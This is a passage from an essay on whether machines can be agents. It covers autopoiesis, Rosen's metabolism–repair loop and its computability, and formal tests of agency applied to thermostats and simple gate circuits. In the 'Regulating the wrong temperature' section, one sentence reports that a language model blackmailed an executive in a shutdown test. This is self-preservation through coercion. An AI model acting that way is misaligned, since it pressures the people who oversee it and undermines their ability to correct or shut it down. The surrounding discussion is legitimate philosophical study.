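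Trial and error can stop the regress for machines too. In the maze experiment of Edlund and colleagues, the best animat evolved to store the doorway signal. Training similarly leads a transformer's attention weights to favour the parts of a text that help to predict the next word. In both cases, an automatic process picked out features relevant to a task without a programmer listing them. Neither case shows that such a process can cope with every new situation.

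Jaeger and colleagues would probably call all this mimicry. They allow that a program can emulate aspects of relevance realization, and even seem to plan ahead, but they say it always does so in response to a target that somebody else has imposed. In their view, a program never faces the problem of relevance, because nothing is good or bad for it. They make a similar complaint about two existing theories of how people decide what matters. In one, the mind weighs competing strategies, such as exploring new options and exploiting what it already knows. In the other, it gives more weight to signals that it can predict well. They accept that both theories are useful, but consider them largely computational and object that both take the agent's goals for granted.

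This suggests that "relevant" has two meanings in their argument. The doorway signal was relevant to getting through the maze, and an algorithm discovered that. In the second sense it was not relevant, because it did not matter to the animat itself. The argument that relevance cannot be formalised concerns the first sense, picking out the right features, and it does not show that machines must be bad at this. The claim that nothing matters to a machine depends instead on Jaeger's premise that only a system that produces itself can have its own goals.

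## Self-maintenance and the separation of software from hardware

The parts of a living cell, such as its proteins, constantly wear out, and the cell survives only by replacing them. A program doesn't wear out, and people maintain the computer that runs it. Many biologists and philosophers think this difference explains why a bacterium, unlike a program, can have goals of its own.

### How a cell makes its own parts

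In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". It means the continuous production by a living system of the parts that make it up. Jaeger illustrates the idea with a free-living cell, in which three processes keep one another going:

| Process | What it provides | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
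| Synthesis | Proteins, DNA and the fatty molecules of the membrane | Nutrients and working enzymes |
| Folding and assembly | Working enzymes, membranes and pumps | New molecules and the right conditions inside the cell |
| Transport through the membrane | Nutrients, removal of waste and the right conditions inside the cell | A membrane and working pumps |

If a poison blocks a cell's pumps, the balance of salts inside the cell changes, new proteins no longer fold into the right shapes, and the cell can't make replacement pumps. A car also stops when its fuel pump breaks, but its other parts don't need the pump to stay intact, so a mechanic can fit a new pump a year later.

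Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, philosophers of biology on whose work Jaeger draws, analyse this kind of dependence in terms of constraints. A constraint steers a process without being changed by it, as a pipe steers water. The membrane is a constraint, and so are enzymes, which speed up particular chemical reactions. In a living cell, each constraint depends on others to produce it and helps to produce at least one other. Biologists call this organisational closure. Mossio, in *Closure, causal*, adds that the parts must together help to determine the conditions under which the whole can exist. The cell is closed only in this respect, because it must constantly take in matter and energy. Candle flames and hurricanes also last only while energy flows through them, but they don't use that energy to build constraints that build further constraints.

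For Moreno and Mossio, an autonomous agent must both produce itself and act in ways that suit its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it swims towards sugar. The philosopher Hans Jonas called an organism's situation "needful freedom" because the organism has some control over what becomes of it but must keep working or die.

### Code that builds its own reader

Engineers keep software and hardware apart so that one computer can run many programs and one program can run on many computers. Jaeger argues that a cell has no such division. Its DNA works as a code, in which a group of three letters stands for an amino acid, a building block of proteins. But the proteins it codes for include the enzymes that read and copy DNA. If DNA is like the tape of a Turing machine, the tape contains instructions for building the reading head, and the cell needs a reading head to carry them out.

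DNA specifies the order of the amino acids in a protein, but the chain then folds according to the laws of physics, in conditions that the whole cell maintains. The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee used the term "semantic closure" for this kind of loop, in which symbols help to build the machinery that interprets them.

By contrast, Jaeger points out that one can store an algorithm, erase it and reload it any number of times without affecting how well it works. It spends no energy on staying in existence. He concludes that an algorithm cannot want or need anything, and that making it larger would not change this. A bigger neural network performs a more complicated calculation but, unlike a cell, it still doesn't build the constraints under which it operates.

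This comparison is lopsided because an algorithm corresponds to a genome rather than to a cell. One can also store a bacterium's DNA sequence in a database, delete it and restore it without harming the sequence. The counterpart of a living cell is a running machine, which can overheat, lose power or wear out. Such machines still differ greatly from cells, because people make their parts and do nearly all of their repairs. That difference comes from how engineers build machines today and doesn't follow from the nature of algorithms.

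### Rosen's loop of metabolism and repair

Robert Rosen's case against algorithmic models of life rests on a mathematical model of self-production that he began to develop in 1958. He later claimed to have proved that no Turing machine could simulate it. He started from two of Aristotle's kinds of cause. When a baker turns flour into bread, the flour is the material cause of the bread, and the baker, who brings about the change, is the efficient cause. Rosen applied this distinction to any function b = f(a), with a as the material cause of b and f as the efficient cause.

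In physics, he thought, the question of what produces f has no real answer, because f is simply a law of nature. In an organism it does have one, because the organism makes the enzymes that turn its food into cell material. His model consists of three functions:

metabolism: B = f(A)

repair: f = Φ(B)

replication: Φ = B(f)

A is the food, f is roughly the set of enzymes, and B is the resulting network of chemicals. Φ uses B to replace f. But Φ needs replacing too, and if another function replaces it, that function also needs replacing, and so on without end. Rosen ended the regress by having B, which the cell already produces, replace Φ. "Replication" here means renewing Φ, not copying DNA.

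Only A now comes from outside. The system produces all of its efficient causes (f, Φ and B), a property Rosen called closure to efficient causation. In chemical terms, an organism must make all the catalysts it needs.

*A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (Mossio, Longo and Stewart, 2009) reconstructs Rosen's argument against simulation as depending on the idea that a computer model can always be divided into separate parts. In Rosen's model of an organism, the component B is both a product and something that acts. In a computer, these would have to be two parts, corresponding to different states of the machine. Something else would then have to produce the part that acts, and the regress of producers would return. Rosen counted a function as simulable only if a Turing machine can finish calculating it in a finite number of steps, and he concluded that no Turing machine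 could do this for an organism.

### Writing the loop as a program

Mossio and colleagues replied by writing the loop in the lambda calculus, which matches a Turing machine in power and lets the same expression serve as a function, an input or a result. This is exactly what B has to do. Write fA for the result of applying f to A. Rosen's equations become:

fA = B

ΦB = f

Bf = Φ

Putting fA in place of B in the last equation gives Φ = (fA)f. Putting both of these into the middle equation gives:

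f = ((fA)f)(fA)

So f has to satisfy an equation that contains f. Call the right-hand side G(f). The lambda calculus can solve every equation of the form f = G(f). Let W be the function that takes any x, applies x to itself and applies G to the result, so that Wx = G(xx). Applying W to itself then gives:

WW = G(WW)

WW is therefore an f that satisfies Rosen's equations, and B and Φ follow from it. Programmers routinely use this kind of definition, which they call recursion. Mossio and colleagues describe the result as a program that writes a second program, which writes a third, which writes the first.

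A short formula can thus describe an endless regress, but running this one never finishes, because expanding f always leaves another f at the front to expand. Mossio and colleagues accept that such computations can be endless. This seems reasonable for a process that must continue as long as the organism lives, though biologists can learn little about real cells from a solution that never reaches a definite result.

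There is also a much simpler way to satisfy the three equations, using three functions in an ordinary programming language. Whatever the input, f returns B, B returns Φ, and Φ returns f. Yet nobody would think this program was alive. Its functions only return one another ready-made, whereas a cell has to make its enzymes from raw materials before the old ones fail. So the equations are computable, but they omit much of what makes the loop important in a cell. Mossio and colleagues suggest that closure may not capture every relevant property of living things, and that a fuller definition might be harder to compute.

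Some of Rosen's defenders argue instead that his loop is impredicative and that no computer can handle impredicative definitions. Such a definition defines something by referring to a collection that includes it, as "the tallest player in the team" does. Mossio and colleagues answer that Rosen's definitions are circular without being impredicative. They add that impredicative definitions can be computable anyway, since a logical system that allows them has served as a basis for programming languages.

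In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (2010), Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues separate Rosen's central insight, that organisms must generate their own catalysts, from his conclusion about computers. They consider the insight uncontroversial but think that people have misunderstood the logic he used to close the loop. Much of the argument has been over his further claim that organisms cannot have simulable models. Letelier had argued in 2003 that autopoietic systems are a special case of Rosen's model and therefore not computable. If so, three decades of computer simulations of autopoiesis had failed to simulate it. Yet *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure* (Cornish-Bowden, Piedrafita Fernández and colleagues, 2013), which shares two authors with the 2010 paper, describes a computer implementation of a simple system of Rosen's type.

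*Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science* (Korbak, 2023) challenges Rosen's assumptions. Rosen's diagrams describe an organism without reference to time or to the materials it is made of. Korbak argues that living systems can't be modelled this way, and that Rosen's argument fails once the model includes time.

### What a simulation leaves out

Much of the remaining disagreement concerns what counts as a model. Rosen distinguished simulating a system from modelling it. A simulation only has to give the right results, but a model's causes must also be arranged like those in the original. In a Turing machine the only efficient cause is the reading head. If a program simulates enzymes that make one another, the enzymes are data, and the head makes every change to them. No computer built so far produces its own reading head by running, so Mossio and colleagues agree with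 Rosen that in this strict sense life is not computable.

In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) still call closure non-computable, meaning that no algorithm can fully describe how an organism produces the conditions for its own existence. They say explicitly that they don't mean closure is impossible to simulate. They present their claim as an interpretation, which is much weaker than a proof about what machines can do.

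Whether a computer's ability to simulate an organism matters for agency depends on whether a simulated agent would be a real one. Simulating a calculator produces real calculation, so if agency is like calculation, a simulated cell connected to sensors and motors might be an agent. If agency is instead like a storm, which produces no rain when simulated, even a perfect simulation of a cell would not be an agent. Rosen's mathematics doesn't establish which comparison is right. Even if no computer could simulate an organism, a computer might still be an agent of another kind.

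### Repair takes time

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, base a theory of agency on the different rates at which the parts of an organism act, decay and need replacing. They start from the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr's revision of Rosen's model, which replaces metabolism and repair with the fabrication of components and their assembly, and give each process its own delay. Suppose an enzyme lasts an hour. The cell can keep the loop going if it needs twenty minutes to make a new one, but the loop breaks if it needs two hours, even though a diagram of what produces what would look the same in both cases.

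They use this approach to separate four conditions that other writers often run together:

| Condition | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerates the constraints that make it up, while taking in matter and energy |
| Goal-directedness | Tends to stay within the conditions in which it can survive |
| Agency | Adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in the light of possible futures |
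| Open-endedness | Rebuilds its own sensors, effectors and norms, and so changes what surviving will involve |

A virus on its own is not autonomous in this sense, because it can't regenerate everything it needs. It can, however, take part in agent-like processes inside a host. López-Díaz and Gershenson also object to calling a system an agent just because it keeps returning to a preferred state, as flames and thermostats do. They cite the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues as an example of this mistake. This criticism seems unfair, because the definition requires norms that come from within the system, which a thermostat lacks.

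López-Díaz and Gershenson call organisational closure "substrate-neutral" and allow that a synthetic, non-living system could be an agent if it regenerated its own constraints, had its own norms of survival and could anticipate. Ordinary machines still rely mainly on people for repair, goals and interpretation, but López-Díaz and Gershenson regard this as a feature of present designs, not a limit in principle. They also propose measurable signs of agency, which they call provisional.

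### Language models as talking libraries

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models fail the conditions of individuality and normativity. A language model does not produce or maintain itself, and it is hard to say whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the network's fixed operations, or the hardware, which is unaffected by whether it is running the model or nothing. The model has no norms of its own, because its developers supply the measure of error that training reduces, and a wrong answer does not put it at risk.

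Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model never detects its own mistakes unless prompted, although it can often find them when asked. That evidence is out of date, since models trained to reason step by step now often correct themselves mid-answer. The standards they use to do this may still come from their training.

Language models come closest to meeting the asymmetry condition, which requires an agent to be the active source of its interactions. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model's response to a prompt with something rolling downhill. But each token a model produces becomes part of its next input, and engineers can add memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and other models to work with. With these additions, a model can partly change the conditions that determine its later responses. Barandiaran and Almendros also compare a model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*,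 who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. But Leonard is plainly an agent, so relying on external notes can't by itself disqualify a language model from being one.

People also have goals that the need to stay alive does not explain, and some risk their lives for a conviction. Barandiaran and Almendros explain these goals by another kind of self-maintenance, in which habits sustain one another and make up a person's identity. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to write a good paper, and the writing helps to keep her a philosopher. An agent may therefore not need to make its own proteins. A software system whose habits sustained one another might also qualify as an agent, provided that it could really fall apart if it stopped acting on them.

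Barandiaran and Almendros propose calling language models "interlocutor automata", meaning automata that can hold a conversation. An automaton can carry out long sequences of operations without supervision, but does not define its own identity or norms. People wrote the models' training text for their own purposes, so the models' output has the structure of purposeful speech. They also call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", and think users supply part of the conversation themselves, much as people do when they imagine talking to an absent friend.

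Their conclusion depends on a theory of mind that ties agency to self-maintenance. They acknowledge that if thinking consists of drawing inferences from representations of the world, it is hard to deny that language models are agents. Someone who holds that view of thinking need not accept their conclusion.

### Regulating the wrong temperature

Dennett, who had defended computational theories of mind for most of his career, came to think that the physical basis of intelligence might matter more than he had supposed. He compared a computer chip to a communist economy, because every transistor receives power no matter how little it contributes. He thought neurons have to work and compete for their energy, like people under capitalism, and suggested that this competition might be essential to intelligence. But programs can simulate competition, as when animats with better scores leave more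 copies of their genomes. Brains also seem to supply some energy even to idle neurons.

In an online exchange about these ideas, a critic of computational theories described a thought experiment in which a woman lies in bed, adjusting the blankets and the window to stay comfortable. Without her knowledge, an alien intelligence scans her and her surroundings and runs a perfect simulation of them on a computer, which will fail if it overheats. The simulated woman wants to go on living, so she keeps adjusting her simulated blankets, but this doesn't cool the computer. Her concern about temperature no longer refers to the temperature her existence depends on.

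The critic's colleague replied that someone could tell her. If she could then read the computer's thermometer and control its fan, she would have as much reason to look after it as a patient has to look after a pacemaker. A commenter pointed out that she already has a drive to survive, because she would die within the simulation if she became too hot or too cold. The thought experiment therefore shows that she is concerned with her survival but directs that concern at the wrong object, her simulated body instead of the computer.

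The critic considers such integration difficult but not impossible. He thinks a simulated person could learn to care for the hardware, but with more trouble than his colleague expects. He argues that adding a sensor gives a machine information without making it care. Knowing about a danger is different from responding to it. People born unable to feel pain often die before adulthood, even though others can tell them that fire burns. His colleague replies that reinforcement learning supplies a reward as well as information, so engineers could penalize the system for damage to its hardware. The critic doubts that this would be the same kind of caring.

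They disagreed in a similar way about replacing a person's neurons with tiny computers that behave identically. The critic argues that artificial neurons might need different care during an illness, or might fail in a hospital scanner. A patient who doesn't know about them can't look after herself properly, and if she is told, she will no longer behave exactly as she would have with her original neurons. This is a good reason to doubt that the replacement would make no difference, but it doesn't show that the patient would stop being an agent.

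The critic also predicts that language models will be too "stuck in simulation" to defend themselves very wilfully. The blackmail in Anthropic's shutdown test somewhat supports his colleague's view, but threatening an executive is much easier than keeping a data centre running.

### A robot that repairs itself

A robot can regulate its own temperature if its thermometer measures the processor that runs its program. Suppose it also charges itself from solar panels and replaces its worn wheels from a crate of spares. Farnsworth (2023), in *How biological codes break causal chains to enable autonomy for organisms*, argues that freedom from outside control requires independence both in how a system regulates itself and in how it is constituted. This robot has some independence in how it regulates itself but very little in how it is constituted, and it will stop moving some time after the spares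 run out. Jaeger would add that engineers supplied its sensors and motors, whereas a cell makes its own.

Suppose the robot runs a small factory that turns ore and sand into every part it needs, including its chips and the factory's own tools. If a memory chip lasts two years and takes a month to make, the program has to start making a replacement in time, or it will be lost when the old chip fails. The software would then help produce the hardware that runs it, much as DNA helps produce the enzymes that read it.

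If self-production is what gives an organism its own goals, it is hard to see why this robot would have none. Jaeger holds that a bacterium's survival is its own goal even though the bacterium has no cognition or intentions, so he can't say that the robot would need them for its survival to matter to it. He could object that someone might copy the robot's program into another machine, but that would make the loss of the robot less final only if someone had already made a copy.

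Nobody knows how to build such a robot. Jaeger thinks it would need an architecture from which its own goals could arise, a way of computing without a strict division between software and hardware, and materials much easier to reconfigure than today's. Field-programmable gate arrays, chips with logic gates that software can reconnect within fixed limits, are among the closest existing devices. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

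However, complete self-sufficiency would be too strict a test. Vitamin B12 is a working part of two human enzymes, and only microbes make it, so strictly speaking people do not make all the catalysts they need. A robot that made all its parts except one type of chip might therefore differ from us only in degree. At present, people make practically all the parts of robots.

Logic gates would not be an obstacle. Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann designed a pattern that builds copies of itself on a grid of identical squares. The pattern contains a description of itself and machinery that builds a new pattern from the description, then copies the description into the new pattern. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its neighbours. Five bits can store the state and a truth table can specify the rule, so gates can carry out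 the whole process. Jaeger accepts that such grids can support self-producing dynamics. The hard part of building the robot would be making its components from physical materials.

Gates can also exist inside a body that makes itself. In 2016 Alec Nielsen, Christopher Voigt and colleagues described software that translates a logical specification into a DNA sequence for the bacterium *E. coli*. High or low gene activity represents 1 or 0. Of the 60 circuits they built, 45 gave the correct output for every combination of inputs. The bacterium makes the proteins for these gates itself, along with its other proteins, so the gates are part of the living material that Jaeger contrasts with computer hardware. The bacterium is still not an agent built from gates, because the rest of the cell does not run on Boolean logic.

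## How agency can be tested in a system of logic gates

Some researchers have proposed tests for agency that use a record of a system's behaviour, or a diagram of its parts, to produce a verdict or a score. None of these tests requires the system to be alive, so researchers can apply them to a circuit as simple as a thermostat's.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing works as its maker intended, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring without knowing what is inside it. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the thing has beliefs and goals. Taking this stance is worthwhile if it gives reliable predictions and saves a lot of work.

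Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explains why it is a borderline case. The rule "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the setting", so assuming a goal does not simplify the explanation. For a falling stone, assuming a goal makes the explanation worse, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain why the stone follows a parabola. The network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a much clearer case for assuming a goal. It can play well without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

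Critics object that this makes agency depend on the observer's convenience. An engineer with a wiring diagram may be able to predict a machine's behavior without attributing goals to it, while a child cannot. The same machine would then be an agent for the child but not for the engineer. Dennett answered with a story about Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. A Martian who watched someone order shares by telephone could predict every sound the caller made, but would miss that a letter, or a call in different words, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett thought this pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it.

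In 1991 Dennett made the same point with the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off by a fixed rule, which logic gates could carry out. People can build a working computer from patterns on this grid, and it could play chess. Someone could predict its next move by updating a vast number of squares, but looking for a good move would be much faster. Dennett granted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, with no further fact to decide between them. But one can calculate how much work a pattern saves.

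### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. It starts with a record of what a system sensed and did. One set of models, the "devices", treats the system as a table of reactions. The other set, the "agents", assumes that it pursues some goal, with occasional mistakes. If A is the probability that the agent models gave to the recorded actions, D is the probability that the device models gave to them, and the observer began with no preference, then Bayes' rule gives:

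P(agent) = A / (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device explanations, the triangle reacts to its last move and to whatever is in front of it, which allows 4^24 lookup tables. In the agent explanations, it is trying to reach one of the balloons. The table gives −ln D and −ln A for several paths, and the lower number marks the better explanation.

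| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

On the straight path, the gap of 6.85 means that the moves are about 940 times as probable under the agent models as under the device models, so P(agent) is 0.999. The last two rows show weaknesses in the test. The triangle that changed goals counts as an agent only if the models allow for such changes. Otherwise, the agent figure is 92.1 and the test classifies the triangle as a device. The random path gets a 92% probability of being a device because the test has no third option.

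The lamp-seeking robot's six steps are short enough to work through by hand. Suppose the agent model wants to face and approach the lamp, and makes a mistake at each step with a fixed probability that could be anything from 0 to 1. Averaged over all those values, the chance of six correct moves is 1/7. The device model begins with no idea how the robot reacts to each combination of sensor readings and last move. With three possible actions, it gives a probability of 1/3 to the first action in each new situation, and 1/2 to the same action when that situation recurs. The six steps contain five situations, one of them twice, so:

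D = (1/3)^5 × 1/2 = 1/486

P(agent) = (1/7) / (1/7 + 1/486) ≈ 0.99

So a circuit with fourteen gates and a stored bit can pass the test. But an engineer who has seen the circuit might give half the device models' weight to the robot's actual rule. D then rises to just over 1/2, and P(agent) falls to about 0.22. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on what the observer already knows, and call it a subjective probability.

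One way to try to remove the observer from the test is to include every possible program as a device and give shorter programs more weight. But a device can then imitate any agent by adding an interpreter, a program that works out the best action for a given goal, so the device explanation can never lose by more than a fixed amount set by the interpreter's length. If slow programs also get less weight, everything may look like an agent instead, because the agent models are not penalized for the time they spend planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by weighting a goal that takes ℓ bits to describe by 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). This correction is needed because the test could otherwise give absurd answers, so it hardly makes the verdict more objective.

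### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Tests that consider only what a system actually does might mistake a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe for an agent that wants to stop the water, but the rock would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. The paper also points out that a system with one yes-or-no choice behaves too simply for a goal to shorten the description of its behavior.

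Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can head left or right, but because of ice it moves in the direction it chose only with probability p, and otherwise slips the other way. Cheese is on the right with probability q, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right:

chance of cheese = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When p is 0.75 and q is 0.9, heading right succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 30% for heading left. An experimenter then changes q to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn about the change through repeated trials. Heading right now succeeds only 30% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese should start heading left. It should also switch if q stays at 0.9 but the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25.

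Kenton and colleagues describe the procedure for a system of any size. The experimenter lists the relevant variables, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese, along with the mechanism that determines each one. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the rest fixed, and records whether the mouse's policy changes. Further experiments cut some of the connections:

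- If the mouse stops caring about the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, its position mattered only as a means.
- If its policy still responds to changes elsewhere once its choice no longer affects anything, the policy was not responding to consequences, and the choice does not count as a decision.

The resulting diagram identifies decisions and the goals they serve. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions. One is that agents always respond to changes in the best possible way, which no animal does. Another is that the experimenter can set every mechanism at will, which is realistic for software but seldom for people.

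### One thermostat, two verdicts

Suppose someone replaces a heater with a cooler but leaves the thermostat alone. The thermostat still sends its "on" signal when the room is too cold, so the room gets colder and the signal stays on. The thermostat does not adapt, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have reversed the rule. The system made up of the thermostat and the process that created it would therefore have adapted, so it counts as an agent.

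Both verdicts are right because they are about different systems. The effects of switching the heater on shaped the thermostat's rule only while engineers were designing it. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished network, because its policy no longer responds to changes in what its actions do. The lamp-seeker also fails the test for this reason, since it turns away from the lamp when its motor wires are swapped. Butlin, by contrast, counts a network that no longer learns as an agent if it learned in the right way.

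A thermostat can do better with very little extra circuitry. Let "cold" be 1 when the room is below the setting, let "fell" be 1 when the temperature has fallen over the last minute, and let S be a stored bit that starts at 0:

on = cold XOR S

S' = (on AND fell) OR (S AND NOT on)

At first this thermostat switches on when the room is cold. If the temperature falls while it is on, the stored bit S becomes 1, and from then on it switches on only when the room is warm. With five gates and that one bit, it adapts to controlling a cooler instead of a heater without a designer's help.

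The thermostat satisfies the short definition but not the full procedure. If the equipment runs all the time whatever the thermostat does, replacing the heater with a cooler will still flip S, even though the thermostat's rule no longer affects the room. The thermostat could avoid this by also storing what happens while it is off, and changing S only when switching makes a difference. That would take more gates and memory, but no new kind of component.

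Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on this definition in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. They say a system has "functional agency" if it acts towards an objective, represents how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. They rate an ordinary thermostat as reactive because it has no model of outcomes and does not adapt. In the improved thermostat, S is a model of outcomes, though only one bit long. Miehling and colleagues add that functional agency is autonomy over means, not ends. Functional agency is therefore evidence of behavioural autonomy, but not of self-determined agency.

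### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Under the definition that Kenton and colleagues use, a system either is an agent or is not. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures goal-directedness by degree, building on Dennett's idea that attributing goals to a system is useful for predicting its behaviour. The measure is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random.

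A goal alone doesn't determine what a clumsy agent will do, so they consider agents of every level of competence. For a single choice, the model is:

P(action) = exp(β × value of action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all actions

When β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes nearly certain. The score uses whichever β predicts the actual behaviour best. With n actions to choose from, it is:

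score = average of [ln P(action taken) − ln(1/n)]

The score for a series of choices is the sum of the scores for each choice. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or right, and heads towards it 80% of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, the best β is ln 2, at which the model's mouse also succeeds 80% of the time. The average of ln P is then −0.50, while random guessing gives ln(1/2), or −0.69, so the score is 0.19 per choice. A mouse that always heads towards the cheese scores 0.69 per choice, the maximum when there are two actions.

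MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score does not depend on the units used to measure value, and that it is zero for any goal the system cannot affect. They also tested it on a grid where an agent must reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it further than its chosen move. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because more ways of moving then reached the target, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score stayed high despite the larger target when they searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target and so reaching that part seemed to be its only goal.

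A thermostat can get the maximum score on this test. If exactly one of "on" and "off" brings the room closer to the setting at each moment, and the thermostat always picks it, each choice adds 0.69 to the score. The thermostat keeps the same score after someone replaces the heater with a cooler, even though it now makes the worse choice every time. Under this measure, reliably defeating a goal is as unlikely to be an accident as reliably achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative score, but that would still not show whether the thermostat could adapt.

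The choice of variables matters even more. If the "goal" can be about the system's own outputs, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, because its goal can always be defined as doing exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues note that scoring a language model on the text it produces would therefore tell us little. A low score may also mean only that the researchers never measured what the system was pursuing. And two goals can predict behavior equally well in one setting but predict different behavior in another, as "get the coin" and "go right" did for the CoinRun agent. MacDermott and colleagues think that working out a network's internal algorithm might solve some of these problems, but that methods for doing so are still at an early stage.

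### Reading the internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a test for state machines that examines their internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which a decision-maker must act without seeing everything relevant. The researcher tries to interpret each internal state as a set of beliefs about what the machine cannot see. The interpretation succeeds only if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires when new input arrives, and the machine's actions are the best ones given its beliefs and some goal.

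The lamp-seeker's bit M is a natural candidate for interpretation, since in the dark M = 1 could mean "the lamp is on the right". This test ignores how the machine was made, so designers, who were the deciding factor for the thermostat, make no difference here. But the interpretation may have little to do with the machine's real surroundings. According to *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which its internal state influences the world.

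Other measures depend only on how a circuit's parts affect one another, not on beliefs or goals. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared a range of these measures on simple automata that had evolved to navigate, in tasks that did or did not require memory of associations. Separate runs of evolution produced successful automata with very different wiring and gates, which allowed Albantakis to distinguish measures that reflect the task and the automaton's outward behaviour from measures that capture differences between the circuits themselves. If two circuits do the same job equally well and differ only on an internal measure, showing that the difference matters for autonomy requires an argument beyond the measurement.

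### Integrated information

The best-known internal measure is Φ (phi), which comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. Tononi holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it affects itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately, and Φ is the measure of that extent.

A much simplified version shows how this depends on wiring. Take two stored bits, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and calculate:

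integration = information the whole carries about its own last state − the sum of what each bit carries about its own last state

If two bits, A and B, each keep their value, the whole carries two bits of information about its past and each part carries one, so integration is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. If the same two components swap values at every step, the whole still carries two bits, but neither part carries any information about its own past, so integration is 2 − 0 = 2. The actual definition of Φ is far more complicated, but it also gives zero to any circuit without feedback.

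Edlund and colleagues calculated integrated information for the evolved gate networks of their maze animats and found that it increased with fitness. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* reports that it also increased as animats adapted to catching falling blocks, especially when the task required them to remember a sequence of events.

In 2024 Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues used the theory to compare a network of four Boolean units with a simple stored-program computer, also made of Boolean units, that they designed to simulate the network exactly. By their calculation, the network formed an integrated whole, while the computer broke up into many small parts with little integration. Running a different program on the computer did not change this. Since both systems used Boolean gates, the gates cannot explain the difference, which came from how the units acted on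 one another. Under the theory, digital hardware with a different layout could score highly.

The theory is heavily disputed. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that an array of XOR gates with the right wiring could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that a large enough grid of simple gates would be conscious, which many people took as a reason to reject the theory. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that any circuit with feedback can be converted into one without feedback by laying out a fresh copy of it for every time step. The new circuit gives the same responses for as long as an experiment lasts. According to the theory, the first circuit is conscious and the second is not, but no behavioural experiment could detect the difference. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling the theory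 pseudoscience.

Even if integrated information theory is right about consciousness, connecting it with agency requires a further argument. Tononi and colleagues offered one in 2022, arguing that only a conscious system truly causes its own actions. Someone who thinks an unconscious system can act for goals has no reason to accept a low Φ as evidence against agency.

### A necessary condition that memory can meet

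A recent proposal sets a lower bar. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that behaviour can mislead us about what is going on inside a system, and sort systems by how they transform their input. With I for input, R for output and T for the rule that connects them, and leaving out random noise, their three classes are:

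| Class | Rule | Description |
|---|---|---|
| I | R(t) = α(t) × I(t) | Scales the input by a factor α that does not depend on it, and has no memory |
| II | R(t) = T[I(t)] | Has memory, but always transforms the input by the same rule |
| III | R(t) = Tₜ[I(t)], and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, R(t)) | Its own activity changes the rule |

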